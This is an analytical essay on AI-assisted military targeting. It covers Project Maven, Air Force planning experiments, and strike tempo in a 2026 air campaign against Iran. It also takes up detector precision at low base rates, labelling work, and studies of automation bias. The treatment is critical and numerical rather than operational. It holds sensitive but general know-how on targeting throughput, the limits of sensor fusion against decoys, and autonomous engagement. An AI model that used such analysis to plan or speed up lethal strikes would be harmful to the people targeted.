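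The evidence for a hundredfold saving in labour in war is thin, though a large saving is still plausible. Probasco's team interviewed unnamed soldiers, officials and contractors and attended one development exercise. She left out operational details because the system was in use, so she does not say whether "performance" means targets per day, minutes per target or something else. The corps practised in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simulations and ended with live rounds fired at practice targets, whereas the 2003 cell faced a real enemy. The 20 people also depended on the work of at least 21 software companies that took part in developing the system.

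Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, went further in an interview that Democracy Now! replayed. He said that in 2003, 50 to 100 people needed six months to plan about 1,000 targets, while in the war with Iran one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Taken literally, his figures mean the labour per target fell by a factor of between 1,300 and 2,600. Sankar sells the product, and he was speaking loosely, first naming the 1991 Gulf War and then correcting himself. His 50 to 100 planners are hard to compare with Probasco's 2,000 staff in the 2003 war, unless the two were counting different offices.

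Fewer people have given figures for latency. Whitworth said that in one exercise, one targeting cell cut the time between sensing a target and engaging it from hours to minutes. Cogbill, a general in the 18th Airborne Corps, told C4ISRNET that passing a target digitally now takes under a minute, but this is a single step. Manson's best example comes from the war in Ukraine, where the Americans identified what they took to be a Russian mobile missile launcher and told the Ukrainians, who hit it 18 minutes later. The Baghdad strike of April 2003 took about an hour, so the Ukrainian one was probably faster. But people remember both cases because they were unusually fast, so neither indicates how long a typical target took.

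### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has timed people and software on the same problems in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The software helped match weapons to targets and write courses of action, which are alternative plans for carrying out a mission. It did not look for targets, which is an earlier step. After the first experiment, in the summer of 2025, the Air Force claimed that software had made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people make.

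For the second, six company teams and one Air Force team had two weeks to build tools that choose the best available weapon for an identified target. The developers watched crews work unaided, then built and revised their software. At the end, the organisers compared crews working alone with crews who had the tools. Major General Robert Claude said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds.

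Breaking Defense calculated a 400-fold difference in speed, which is correct for plans per minute. For a commander waiting for a set of plans, the wait falls from 960 seconds to 8, a 120-fold gain. The rest of the 400-fold difference comes from getting ten plans instead of three, and the extra seven help only if somebody has a use for them. In the Air Force's own account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Deb Henley reports that two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. A commander will normally carry out only one of the roughly 300 solutions each company generated per problem.

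Air Force accounts of the plans' quality conflict. Henley wrote that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". General Claude said the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and contained subtle errors, such as the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Both could be right if the crews also made many mistakes, but neither gives the crews' error rate. Henley adds that one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. At 70 per cent, three plans in ten are faulty, and a person has to identify them.

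In the third experiment, in September 2025, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain had an hour to solve problems that ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled navy ship. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people typically took around 19 minutes to write courses of action, and 48 per cent of these were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's courses of action met the same standard.

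Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, qualified this result heavily in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the crews under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone used unclassified stand-ins for the real networks and data. The company with the best tool had prepared the briefing material for its software by adjusting every spreadsheet and translating the written guidance. The time of under a minute presumably excludes this work. Organisers added weather by hand because the simulation could not fully include it.

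The comparison also sets the best of several tools against people in general. The Air Force's account gives no scores for the other tools, and the best crew may have done much better than 48 per cent. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps in developing a plan that a force can execute. The experiments are therefore good evidence that software can draft plans in seconds once somebody has prepared the data, but they don't show that it would speed up an attack by a similar factor.

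### Latency and throughput

An example with invented numbers shows how much such a gain speeds up the whole kill chain. Suppose one target takes three hours to pass through the chain, and machine learning makes the first two steps twenty times faster.

| Step | Minutes before | Minutes after |
|---|---|---|
| Find | 60 | 3 |
| Fix | 20 | 1 |
| Track | 10 | 10 |
| Target (vetting, choice of weapon, approval) | 45 | 45 |
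| Engage | 15 | 15 |
| Assess | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 180 | 104 |

Finding and fixing together fall from 80 minutes to 4, but the total falls only from 180 to 104. The twentyfold gain has become a 1.7-fold gain. A perfect detector that needed no time at all would still leave 100 minutes, so no improvement in these two steps can make the whole chain even twice as fast. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If the steps that software accelerates take up a share *p* of the original time, and the software makes them *s* times faster, the overall gain is

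1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is 80/180 and *s* is 20, which gives 1.73.

To gain more, a military has to shorten the other steps. Suppose staff spend 19 of the 45 minutes in the "target" step writing courses of action, and software like the Air Force's best tool cuts this to one minute. The total falls to 86 minutes, an overall speedup of 2.1 times. The remaining 26 minutes of that step go to legal checks, estimates of harm to civilians and waiting for approval. Commanders could shorten those too, but that would change how much scrutiny a target gets.

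All of this concerns latency, the time taken to process one target. Because teams can work on different targets at once, the slowest step limits throughput, the number of targets completed in a day. Suppose that each step has one team. Before the software arrives, the team that finds targets is the slowest, at one an hour, so the headquarters completes 24 a day. With the software, that team finds 20 an hour. The vetting team, which takes 45 minutes per target, is now the slowest, and the headquarters completes 32 a day. Finding targets 20 times faster has therefore raised throughput by a third.

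If the finders pass on every target, about 150 are waiting for vetting after eight hours, and a new one at the back of the queue would wait more than four days. Average latency then gets worse, because the first step got faster and the fourth did not. A sensible staff would put the urgent targets first and drop others, but sorting them also takes work.

The headquarters could instead hire more vetting teams. It would need 15 to keep up with 20 targets an hour, and more teams for tracking, engagement and assessment. It would then attack 480 targets a day and need aircraft and bombs for all of them. Stanley seems to have drawn a similar lesson from Maven's early years. According to Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, an online summary of a talk he gave in 2026, he argued that giving AI to individual operators had fixed only one step, and that the process around them had always been the bottleneck.

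### The 2026 campaign against Iran

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a large air campaign against Iran, which the Americans called Operation Epic Fury. It was the first big test of the Maven Smart System at full scale. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that US forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Sentinel Assam's *US Strikes 1,000+ Iran Targets in Operation Epic Fury*. Fox News' *US strikes more than 1,700 targets in Iran during first 72 hours* takes its figure from a Central Command fact sheet. Singh's *How AI is reshaping modern warfare* cites a Pentagon figure of over 2,000 in four days. Democracy Now! reported 11,000 as the war entered its 32nd day, and Stanley told a conference in September that the total was 13,000 in 38 days. Subtracting each total from the next gives a rough daily pace.

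| Period | Targets struck by US forces | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days 2–3 | 700 | 350 |
| Day 4 | 300 | 300 |
| Days 5–32 | 9,000 | about 320 |
| Days 33–38 | 2,000 | about 330 |

The daily pace varied around these averages. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* found that the bombing picked up between days 7 and 10 and then settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. But after the first day, the pace was usually well under half its initial level.

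The opening day's total is the figure people most often credit to AI. CSIS's explainer calls it ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said only that the operation had doubled the scale of the "shock and awe" bombing of Iraq in 2003, according to NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* (2026). If both were counting targets in a day, the tenfold claim implies an older capacity of about 100, and Cooper's implies about 500. Cooper may have meant aircraft or bombs instead. Even so, it would be odd for the United States to have managed half of the 2026 scale in 2003 if it could handle only a tenth of the targets. A proper comparison with 2003, or with the air war of 1991, would need official counts of targets per day on the same definition, and neither claim comes with them.

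Other campaigns show how much the pace of strikes depends on what a government is trying to do. The monitoring group Airwars notes that the US-led coalition against Islamic State declared just over 3,000 targets hit in its first six months, or about 16 a day. At the height of that war, in battles such as Mosul and Raqqa, the coalition reported dropping 500 munitions in a single day, when Maven's first software had barely been deployed, if at all. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one building may take several bombs, but machine learning can't account for a thirtyfold difference between two phases of the same war.

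The first day over Iran also has simpler explanations. Caine called it the result of "months and in some cases years" of planning against these particular targets. The United States had spent 30 days moving hundreds of fighters and two aircraft carriers into the region, and more than 100 aircraft took off in the first wave. According to CSIS's count, these forces were working from a long-standing target list. The strikes were thus largely deliberate targeting, with most targets found beforehand. Machine learning may have helped to prepare and update that list, as Sankar's claim implies, but that contribution would have come before the 24 hours covered by the first-day total. Manson herself said that the total was "not exclusively down to AI".

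Strikes fell on the second day even though the software was no slower. On Manson's figures it could process 5,000 targets a day, while US forces struck an average of about 340 a day over the 38 days. The older version's 1,000 a day would have been enough for every day except possibly the first. So unless staff had to reject most of what the software proposed, the fivefold gain from language models cannot have raised the number of strikes much. It may have saved labour or let staff choose among more candidates.

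CSIS gives several reasons for the slower pace. Aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. Central Command was probably sparing with its long-range missiles, at around $3.5 million each, until the destruction of Iran's air defences allowed aircraft to fly closer and drop guided bombs costing less than $100,000. That change, rather than any new software, explains the increase after day 7. CSIS also thinks the supply of new targets probably shrank as staff used up the original list, because each new target had to be identified, validated and planned for.

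Machine learning could have mattered most for this last limit. If Maven helped staff to replace the targets they had struck, the pace of 300 to 500 a day might have been lower without it. Mobile missile launchers are a plausible example, since advocates originally wanted detectors for such fleeting targets. Singh quotes the missile expert Fabian Hoffmann as saying that image recognition may help American and Israeli forces to find launchers in drone footage, which soldiers once had to watch for hours. Public evidence does not confirm that it does. Newsmax reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, and the official totals do not separate launchers found during operations from buildings that had been on a list for years. Machine learning probably made a real difference to how many new targets staff could prepare, but the evidence does not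 show how large it was, and most of the first day's pace has other explanations.

The supply of munitions limits how many targets a military can strike, however quickly software finds them. FPRI's *Over 5,000 Munitions Shot in the First 96 Hours* (2026) argues that the deciding factor in such a war is the industrial capacity to keep strikes and defences supplied. A commentary from the British defence institute RUSI estimates that replacing the more than 500 Tomahawk missiles fired in the war will take at least five years. Stanley, who calls the 13,000 strikes "using AI at scale", told the same September conference that the department was already good at such tactical uses. He now wants to apply data and software to supply chains, because he doubts that the United States could sustain this kind of war for months or years.

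## Does automation reduce the data load or add to it?

Militaries bought software such as Maven to deal with video that nobody had time to watch. In the war with Iran, Maven could apparently process far more targets in a day than US forces struck. Critics think such software leaves staff with too many alerts instead of too much video, and encourages militaries to buy still more sensors. Defenders answer that most of the video would otherwise go unwatched. Much of the dispute depends on how rare the targets are and what staff would have done without the software.

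### How automation could add to the load

Lucy Suchman, in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, examines activity-based intelligence, which American agencies adopted for wars in which fighters wear no uniform. Analysts cannot recognise such an enemy by appearance, so they record how people and vehicles usually move through an area and look for departures from the pattern. Letitia Long, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, argued for the method in 2013 and compared the job to searching an ocean for an object that might or might not be a fish. The agencies had moved from occasional reconnaissance to continuous surveillance, and Long admitted that analysing the results could be "overwhelming". Suchman argues that threats were hard to pick out partly because the new surveillance had produced so much data and noise. Companies then offered software to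 automate the search for patterns.

The critics' argument has five steps:

1. A military that cannot find its enemy buys more sensors.
2. The sensors deliver more data than analysts can examine.
3. The military buys software to examine the data.
4. The software finds things that people had missed, so commanders decide that further sensors would be worth having.
5. The further sensors lead to more alerts, which people must check, and the shortage of analysts returns.

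Some of the best evidence for the early steps comes from people who wanted more automation. In *Intelligence in a Data-Driven Age*, Weinbaum and Shanahan (2018) wrote that the Pentagon planned to field thousands of unmanned aircraft, vessels and ground vehicles without a clear path for analysing their data. Shanahan was running Maven at the time. He and Weinbaum warned that more collection does not necessarily mean better intelligence, and used the term "success catastrophes" for collecting more than analysts can cope with. They wrote that agencies were storing everything they collected in the hope that it would eventually include whatever they needed.

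Zelaya and Keeley (2020), two US Army officers, made a similar complaint about headquarters in *The Input-Output Problem*. They compared the American military to a network under a cyberattack that floods it with traffic, except that the military was flooding itself. A battalion that wants an air strike sends its request through at least six tiers of command, and staff at each tier process it again. The whole system works to a 96-hour planning cycle. Staff who read everything may miss the deadline, and reading less to meet it leads to more mistakes.

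Zelaya and Keeley, unlike Suchman, conclude that the military needs more AI. They want software to condense orders and draft target lists so that more units can submit requests in time. This would help a battalion that now misses the deadline, but the headquarters above it would receive more requests, as critics predict. Zelaya and Keeley presumably expect software to handle the additional requests too, though they don't estimate how many would still need a person.

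The fourth step has the weakest support. In *Imaginaries of omniscience* (2022), Suchman argues that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created and Robert Work helped to chair, treated every weakness of AI as a reason to invest more in it. The commissioners warned, for instance, that AI would compress decisions from minutes to seconds and overtax human thinking, and then recommended pursuing autonomous weapons. This is a fair criticism of their reasoning, but it doesn't establish that successful detectors lead militaries to buy sensors. The thousands of unmanned vehicles that worried Weinbaum and Shanahan were in the Pentagon's plans when Maven had barely begun. If militaries would buy more sensors anyway, detection software reduces the load, and it adds to the load only where they buy sensors because of it.

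Industry sources told CSIS that the number of data sources feeding Maven at US Central Command had risen significantly since 2024, when it was 179. That fits the critics' account, although the military may have connected existing sources to Maven rather than bought new sensors.

Suchman also quotes a 1997 report to the US Air Force in which Mica Endsley, later the Air Force's chief scientist, and her colleagues suggested that linking sensors directly to weapons would make the volume of data easier to handle. Missiles or mines with their own sensors could then attack predefined classes of threat on their own. Whether that would be a sensible response to overload depends on how many of the alerts are false.

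### A million objects and a hundred targets

Suppose sensors observe 1,000,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. The base rate, the share of real targets among everything observed, is 0.01 per cent. A detector finds 90 per cent of the real targets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. Staff receive 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones. The detector's precision, the share of its alerts that are real targets, is 90 out of 10,089, or 0.9 per cent. At two minutes per alert, one analyst would need about 336 hours, more than eight working weeks, to check them all.

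Precision is this low because there are so many harmless objects to be wrong about. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of real targets that the detector finds and *f* the share of other objects that it wrongly flags, then

precision = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When targets are rare, precision gets close to a half only if the false-alarm rate *f* is about as low as the base rate *b*. In this example, *f* would have to be about 0.01 per cent, a hundredth of the earlier rate.

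| | False-alarm rate of 1% | False-alarm rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 90 | 90 |
| False alerts | 9,999 | about 100 |
| Real targets missed | 10 | 10 |
| Precision | 0.9% | about 47% |
| Hours of checking | about 336 | about 6 |

Defenders of the software can also cite the first column, where the detector removes about 99 per cent of the objects from view. Without it, examining all one million objects at two minutes each would take more than 33,000 hours, so analysts would realistically examine only a sample. In the same 336 hours, they could examine about 10,000 objects chosen at random and expect to find one real target, compared with up to 90 using the detector.

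Actual data volumes strengthen this reply. According to CSIS, a think tank, some drones filmed around the clock during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and nobody reviewed the footage. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. Even if a detector removed 99 per cent of the work, Maxar's imagery alone would still require about 310.

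Unwatched footage creates no work, but every alert is a task for somebody. An analyst who used to ignore most of the video and now has 10,000 alerts to check has more to do, as the critics say, but each hour of work also finds far more targets, as the defenders say. Staff could leave some alerts unchecked, but they might later have to explain why they ignored a real one.

The base rate also varies from place to place. Suppose the military doubles its sensors and points the new ones at a quieter region, where a second million objects include only 10 real targets. The same detector adds 9 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so checking time doubles but the number of targets found rises by only a tenth. On a front line where 100,000 of a million objects are enemy vehicles and positions, the same detector would give 90,000 true alerts and 9,000 false ones, a precision of 91 per cent. The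 critics' case is therefore strongest in the kind of war Suchman writes about, where a few fighters live among many civilians, and weakest in a battle between large armies.

If alerts must also pass a second, infrared detector with the same error rates, and the two err independently, about 81 real targets and 100 false ones remain, and precision rises to about 45 per cent. But mistakes are often not independent. A fuel tanker has roughly a launcher's shape in both kinds of image, and an enemy can build a heated decoy. Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the US Naval Institute, call it an open question whether combining sensors makes a system harder to fool. The enemy has more to fake, but the extra inputs also create more ways to deceive the software.

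These numbers count against Endsley's proposal. A weapon that attacked every alert in the first example would strike 111 wrong objects for each real target. Even with the better detector, more than half of its attacks would be mistakes. A commander could reduce the errors by confining the weapon to an area where almost every vehicle belongs to the enemy, but somebody has to establish that such an area exists and that it stays that way. Data overload is a reason to filter what people see, but a poor reason to stop them from checking alerts, because alerts most need checking in places with the most harmless objects.

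### Published detection rates

The early accuracy figures for Maven are modest. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, reports that the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy a week after combat trials of its first product began in the Middle East, in December 2017. In a 2024 Bloomberg comparison reported by the Kyiv Independent, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent. In snow, Maven's figure fell to 30 per cent.

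Given the improvements that Manson describes, the detectors used during the war with Iran may have done much better than the 2024 results. CSIS wrote in 2026 that people can now validate the software's labels quickly, but it gave no detection rates.

The comparison also leaves out the false-alarm rate, which matters more than the detection rate when targets are rare. If the detector from the example found Maven's 60 per cent of targets instead of 90, with its false-alarm rate still at 1 per cent, its precision would be 0.6 per cent. Raising detection to the soldiers' 84 per cent would increase precision to only 0.8 per cent, whereas cutting false alarms to 0.01 per cent, with detection still at 60, would increase it to 37.5 per cent. A detector that recognises fewer tanks than a soldier does can still save soldiers a great deal of work if it rarely mistakes anything else for a tank. The soldiers'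 84 per cent also does not measure how well they would do after nine hours of watching an empty road.

In snow, the software detects 30 per cent of tanks and gives no alert for the rest. Staff who see fewer alerts may conclude that there are fewer tanks.

Jatho and Kroll explain why a detector that scores well in a test may do worse after such changes. General Mike Murray, who led the US Army's modernisation command, said in 2021 that he couldn't imagine software failing to beat a gunner at recognising vehicles on flash cards, where a pass might be 90 per cent. Jatho and Kroll reply that flash cards test only part of the job. A gunner also has to judge why something in a scene might be a target and notice when a scene resembles nothing seen before. A detector applies the patterns it has learned and produces an answer even when the scene is unfamiliar.

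Jatho and Kroll add that people cope far better than neural networks with dirt or rain on a lens, electrical noise and missing parts of an image. Engineers can train a network on one of these distortions until it matches or beats people, but the improvement doesn't carry over to the others. Networks also score lower on new images drawn from the same source as their training data, while people do not. Image recognition has advanced since Jatho and Kroll wrote in February 2022, and better networks would narrow these gaps. To find out by how much, a military would have to test them in the conditions where it means to use them, including against an enemy who is trying to hide.

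### Labelling, cleaning and retraining

People have to prepare the images a detector learns from. Suchman recounts that people labelled 150,000 images by hand for Maven's first training set. Shanahan said that staff had to clean up the video and then find "the juicy parts where there's activity". The team trained the software on thousands of hours of archived battlefield footage from the Middle East, but the trial area differed enough that the software needed further rounds of work.

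Labelling is dull, and Trajectory Magazine notes that it can lead to burnout and to mistakes from fatigue. Engineers treat the labels as correct ("ground truth") and use them both to train and to test the detector. If labellers consistently mark a type of tractor as a launcher, the detector learns to do the same, and the test counts its answer as correct.

Some labels also require information that an image doesn't contain. *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* (Suchman, 2025) mentions a reported category, "ISIS pickup truck". A camera can record a pickup truck, but evidence of its connection to Islamic State usually has to come from elsewhere. If a labeller guesses wrongly, the intelligence error becomes part of the training data. Suchman's larger concern is who counts as a legitimate target, a question that better labelling would not settle.

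Rare targets add to the problem because they provide few training examples. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who chaired the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board, said in 2017 that terrorism was a much harder problem for AI than traffic because it happens so seldom. When targets are rare, analysts get many false alerts, and engineers have too few of the images they need to reduce those alerts. Engineers can stage examples on a training range, but only of things they already expect the enemy to do.

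Suppliers have had trouble learning what data they would be working with. In April 2021 the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center invited companies to bid for work preparing data, and some asked about the data's format, size and sources. According to Suchman, the center replied to one such question that this level of detail was not available. The center may have been too early in its planning to know, since this was a general agreement under which it would place specific orders later.

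How much this labour matters depends on how long a detector remains useful. If we guess that labelling an image takes one minute, 150,000 images take 2,500 hours, the same time needed to check the alerts from about seven and a half million objects in the earlier example. Labelling is a small part of the total work if the detector is used for a year on billions of objects, but it may become one of the largest parts if the enemy changes its camouflage every month and the team has to start again each time.

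Analysts also need practice. Jatho and Kroll warn that operators who no longer perform a task unaided lose the skill they need to catch the software's mistakes, much as people who always follow satellite navigation forget how to find their way. They find teams that divide a job between people and machines most promising, and cite chess, where weak players using computers well have beaten both grandmasters and the best programs. To keep analysts able to catch bad alerts, a military may have to make them spend some hours watching raw video, which uses up part of the time the detector saved.

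### Cheap prediction and costly judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay give an economic explanation of why human work persists. They argue that machine learning makes prediction cheaper, which raises the value of the good data and judgement people need to use predictions, just as people buy more butter when bread becomes cheaper. Prediction means filling in missing information from the data available, such as concluding that a shape is probably a launcher. Judgement means deciding what matters and how much, for example how many false alarms a staff should accept to find one more launcher.

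In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay uses a weather forecast to illustrate the difference between prediction and judgment. Software can estimate the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet.

Goldfarb and Lindsay think one human judgement can cover thousands of predictions if people can state in advance exactly what should follow from each result. They sort military tasks by whether people can do this and whether there are enough good data.

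| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgement** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when it leads to targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

The same detector may belong in different parts of this table depending on its task. Counting parked lorries at a well-photographed base is close to the first cell. Looking for a new type of launcher with few training images is a sparse-data task, and it becomes dangerous if a commander has already decided that the software's answer is enough to justify an attack. Goldfarb and Lindsay class most intelligence work as shared between people and machines. Software can help staff cope with the overload, but they must put a lot of effort into guiding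 and auditing it, particularly when the mission changes and the old data no longer apply.

Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument supports the critics only up to a point, because judgement can become more valuable without taking more hours. In the million-object example, the better detector cut checking from 336 hours to about 6, so total checking would fall unless commanders used the time saved to watch more places. But commanders in war seldom feel that they know enough about the enemy, so Goldfarb and Lindsay are probably right to expect demand for predictions to grow.

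### What organisations do with the time they save

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay argues that software performs well in business because companies have arranged their work around it. They agree on data formats, collect the same information every day and know what they want the software to achieve. He finds that war meets almost none of the eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell consider favourable to machine learning without difficulty. Machine learning works best with many past examples and clear feedback, but each war has features of its own, and military goals are often vague and disputed. It also works best when the patterns it learns don't change quickly, which Lindsay points out conflicts with the popular belief that AI will speed war up. Only tolerance for error seems easier to meet, since commanders accept some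 mistakes on the battlefield.

Lindsay still accepts that much military machine learning already works. He expects the best results where military work is most like office work, as in intelligence analysis, logistics and medicine. His argument is compatible with using machine learning to help find targets, though it suggests that an army would gain little by installing a detector and leaving everything else unchanged.

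Automation would also need people to keep the software working. Lindsay cites David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on President Reagan's planned missile shield because he thought nobody could make its software reliable. Parnas observed that military programs became dependable only after repairs in the field. The armed forces flew programmers to ships by helicopter, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. Modern detectors also need specialists on call, for example when it snows.

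Staff generally understand a situation better when they share more information across an organisation, but *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* warns that the benefit can shrink greatly once people have more than they can take in. Weinbaum and Shanahan nonetheless want every analyst to start with all potentially relevant data from every possible source. They rely on algorithms to reduce the data to a manageable amount, so their proposal depends on how well those algorithms filter it.

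Whether automation leaves staff with less to do also depends on what their superiors ask of them. Lindsay served with a special operations task force in Anbar, in western Iraq. In his account, which Suchman cites, the unit's intelligence work reinforced its narrow view of the province and its preference for direct action, and the unit put its mandate to produce targets ahead of understanding the people who mattered locally. Staff in a unit like that would probably use any time saved on watching video to find more people to raid.

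## Do people still have time to judge what the machine proposes?

A headquarters with 20 reviewers, each working a 12-hour shift, has 14,400 minutes of review time a day. If the software proposes 1,000 targets a day, each gets 14.4 minutes of one person's attention, and at 5,000 that falls to 2.9 minutes. The number of reviewers is invented, but the target counts are the daily outputs Manson gave for Maven before and after it had language models.

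If *R* reviewers each work *H* minutes and share *N* proposals, they have *RH*/*N* minutes for each proposal. A faster search raises *N* but not *R* or *H*, so the review time per proposal shrinks unless commanders add staff or hours. To keep 14.4 minutes per target at 5,000 proposals, this headquarters would need 100 reviewers.

A careful reviewer checks whether the software has identified the object correctly and whether it is still there, whether any source other than the image supports the label, whether the place is on the no-strike list, and who is nearby. Suppose the image takes 2 minutes to check, the second source 4, the list 1 and the people nearby 5. The total of 12 minutes fits within 14.4, but a reviewer with 2.9 minutes can check the image and do little else. That reviewer has no time to look for a second source, which is the check most likely to expose a mistake by the software.

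The average can understate the time available for proposals that need close review, because reviewers can deal with others quickly. If they can reject 3,000 of the 5,000 in half a minute each, they have about 6.5 minutes for each of the other 2,000. They have far more time if they closely examine only the targets that forces will actually attack. US forces struck about 340 targets a day in Iran, which would allow 42 minutes for each. These figures therefore don't prove that anybody rushed the reviews in that war. But the average can also hide short periods when reviewers have to rush. If 50 proposals for fleeting targets arrive within the same ten minutes, the 20 reviewers have four minutes for each, even if few proposals arrive during the rest of the day.

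### Too much trust and too little

People who have enough time to question the software may still not do so. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. An analyst might approve a strike on a fuel tanker because the detector labelled it a launcher, which psychologists call an error of commission. Or the analyst might never look at a launcher under netting because no alert appeared, which is an error of omission. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is sound.

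In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) looked for both tendencies among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They first practised five times, with no time limit and with feedback after each attempt. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds per image and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. Recommendations were correct or incorrect at random.

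People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it, while those who know more see its limits.

The curve shows how far advice moved people, not how often it misled them, since changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right. Relatively few participants were also at the expert end. A bigger difficulty is that participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, against 2.5 expected from guessing. Many of them apparently couldn't do the task even with unlimited time, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice.

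### Cadets and civilians

Soldiers might behave differently from the general public. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Of 529 cadets invited, 236 completed it, for a small course bonus. The researchers compared these cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice against a guide.

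| | General public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong AI advice (automation bias) | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice (algorithm aversion) | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The percentages in the table are shares of all the rounds counted, whether the advice was right or wrong. Kahn and colleagues estimated that, when the advice was wrong, the public followed it 18.2 per cent of the time and the cadets 8.3 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI.

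Kahn and colleagues conclude that people reject good advice from a machine much more often than they accept bad advice. The number of rounds casts doubt on this. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and about 44 per cent of rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 520 rounds with advice. Kahn and colleagues count 516, so they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, although they describe their test as limited to advice that contradicted it. If so, a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would count as averse to algorithms, and the figures of about 45 per cent are weak evidence of distrust.

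This problem weakens the finding on automation bias less. Cadets followed wrong advice less than the public did, even though they presumably had more chances to be misled. They got 77 per cent of their practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the public, so wrong advice would have contradicted them more often.

The reason for the difference is harder to establish. The cadets knew more about AI, which West Point teaches to all of them, but background in AI had no significant effect in the adjusted comparison. The cadets may have tried harder, or trusted their own judgment because they were good at the task. The two surveys were also three years apart, and ChatGPT was released in between. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training caused the difference, and their design could not detect errors of omission.

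### Random advice about killing

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much heavier reliance on bad advice. Their participants played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each photograph marking the people in it as enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible agreed or disagreed with the answer, after which the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed in half of the trials, regardless of whether the participant was right.

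The first experiment had 135 participants from a university, and the second had 423 Americans online. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67.3 per cent in the second. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, worse than chance, in the second.

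Making the machine humanlike had little effect in the online experiment. Participants changed their answers 67.9 per cent of the time when a talking, humanlike robot disagreed with them, and 65.1 per cent of the time when a plain machine disagreed by text. This is relevant to targeting software, which usually shows its proposals on a screen. Participants were more willing to abandon the answer "enemy" than "civilian", so people may resist bad advice somewhat better when it would lead them to kill.

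Participants had some reason to defer to the robot. They rated its ability at the task well above their own and never learned whether their own answers or the robot's were right. Those who changed their answers had also been less confident at first, at around 50 on a scale of 100, compared with about 66 for those who did not. Deferring to an apparently better judge when unsure is reasonable, but it failed here because the robot's answers were random and nothing on the screen allowed participants to find that out.

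This may explain much of the gap between the studies. Kahn and colleagues counted rounds in which people could compare the aircraft with a guide, whereas participants in the drone task had only a fading memory of a symbol. The studies also differed in their participants, tasks and ways of counting, so the comparison is loose. But if people lean on advice most when they cannot check it, the minutes reported at the start of this section matter a great deal, because a reviewer with no time to open a second source is in much the same position as the drone participants.

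### What simulated tasks cannot show

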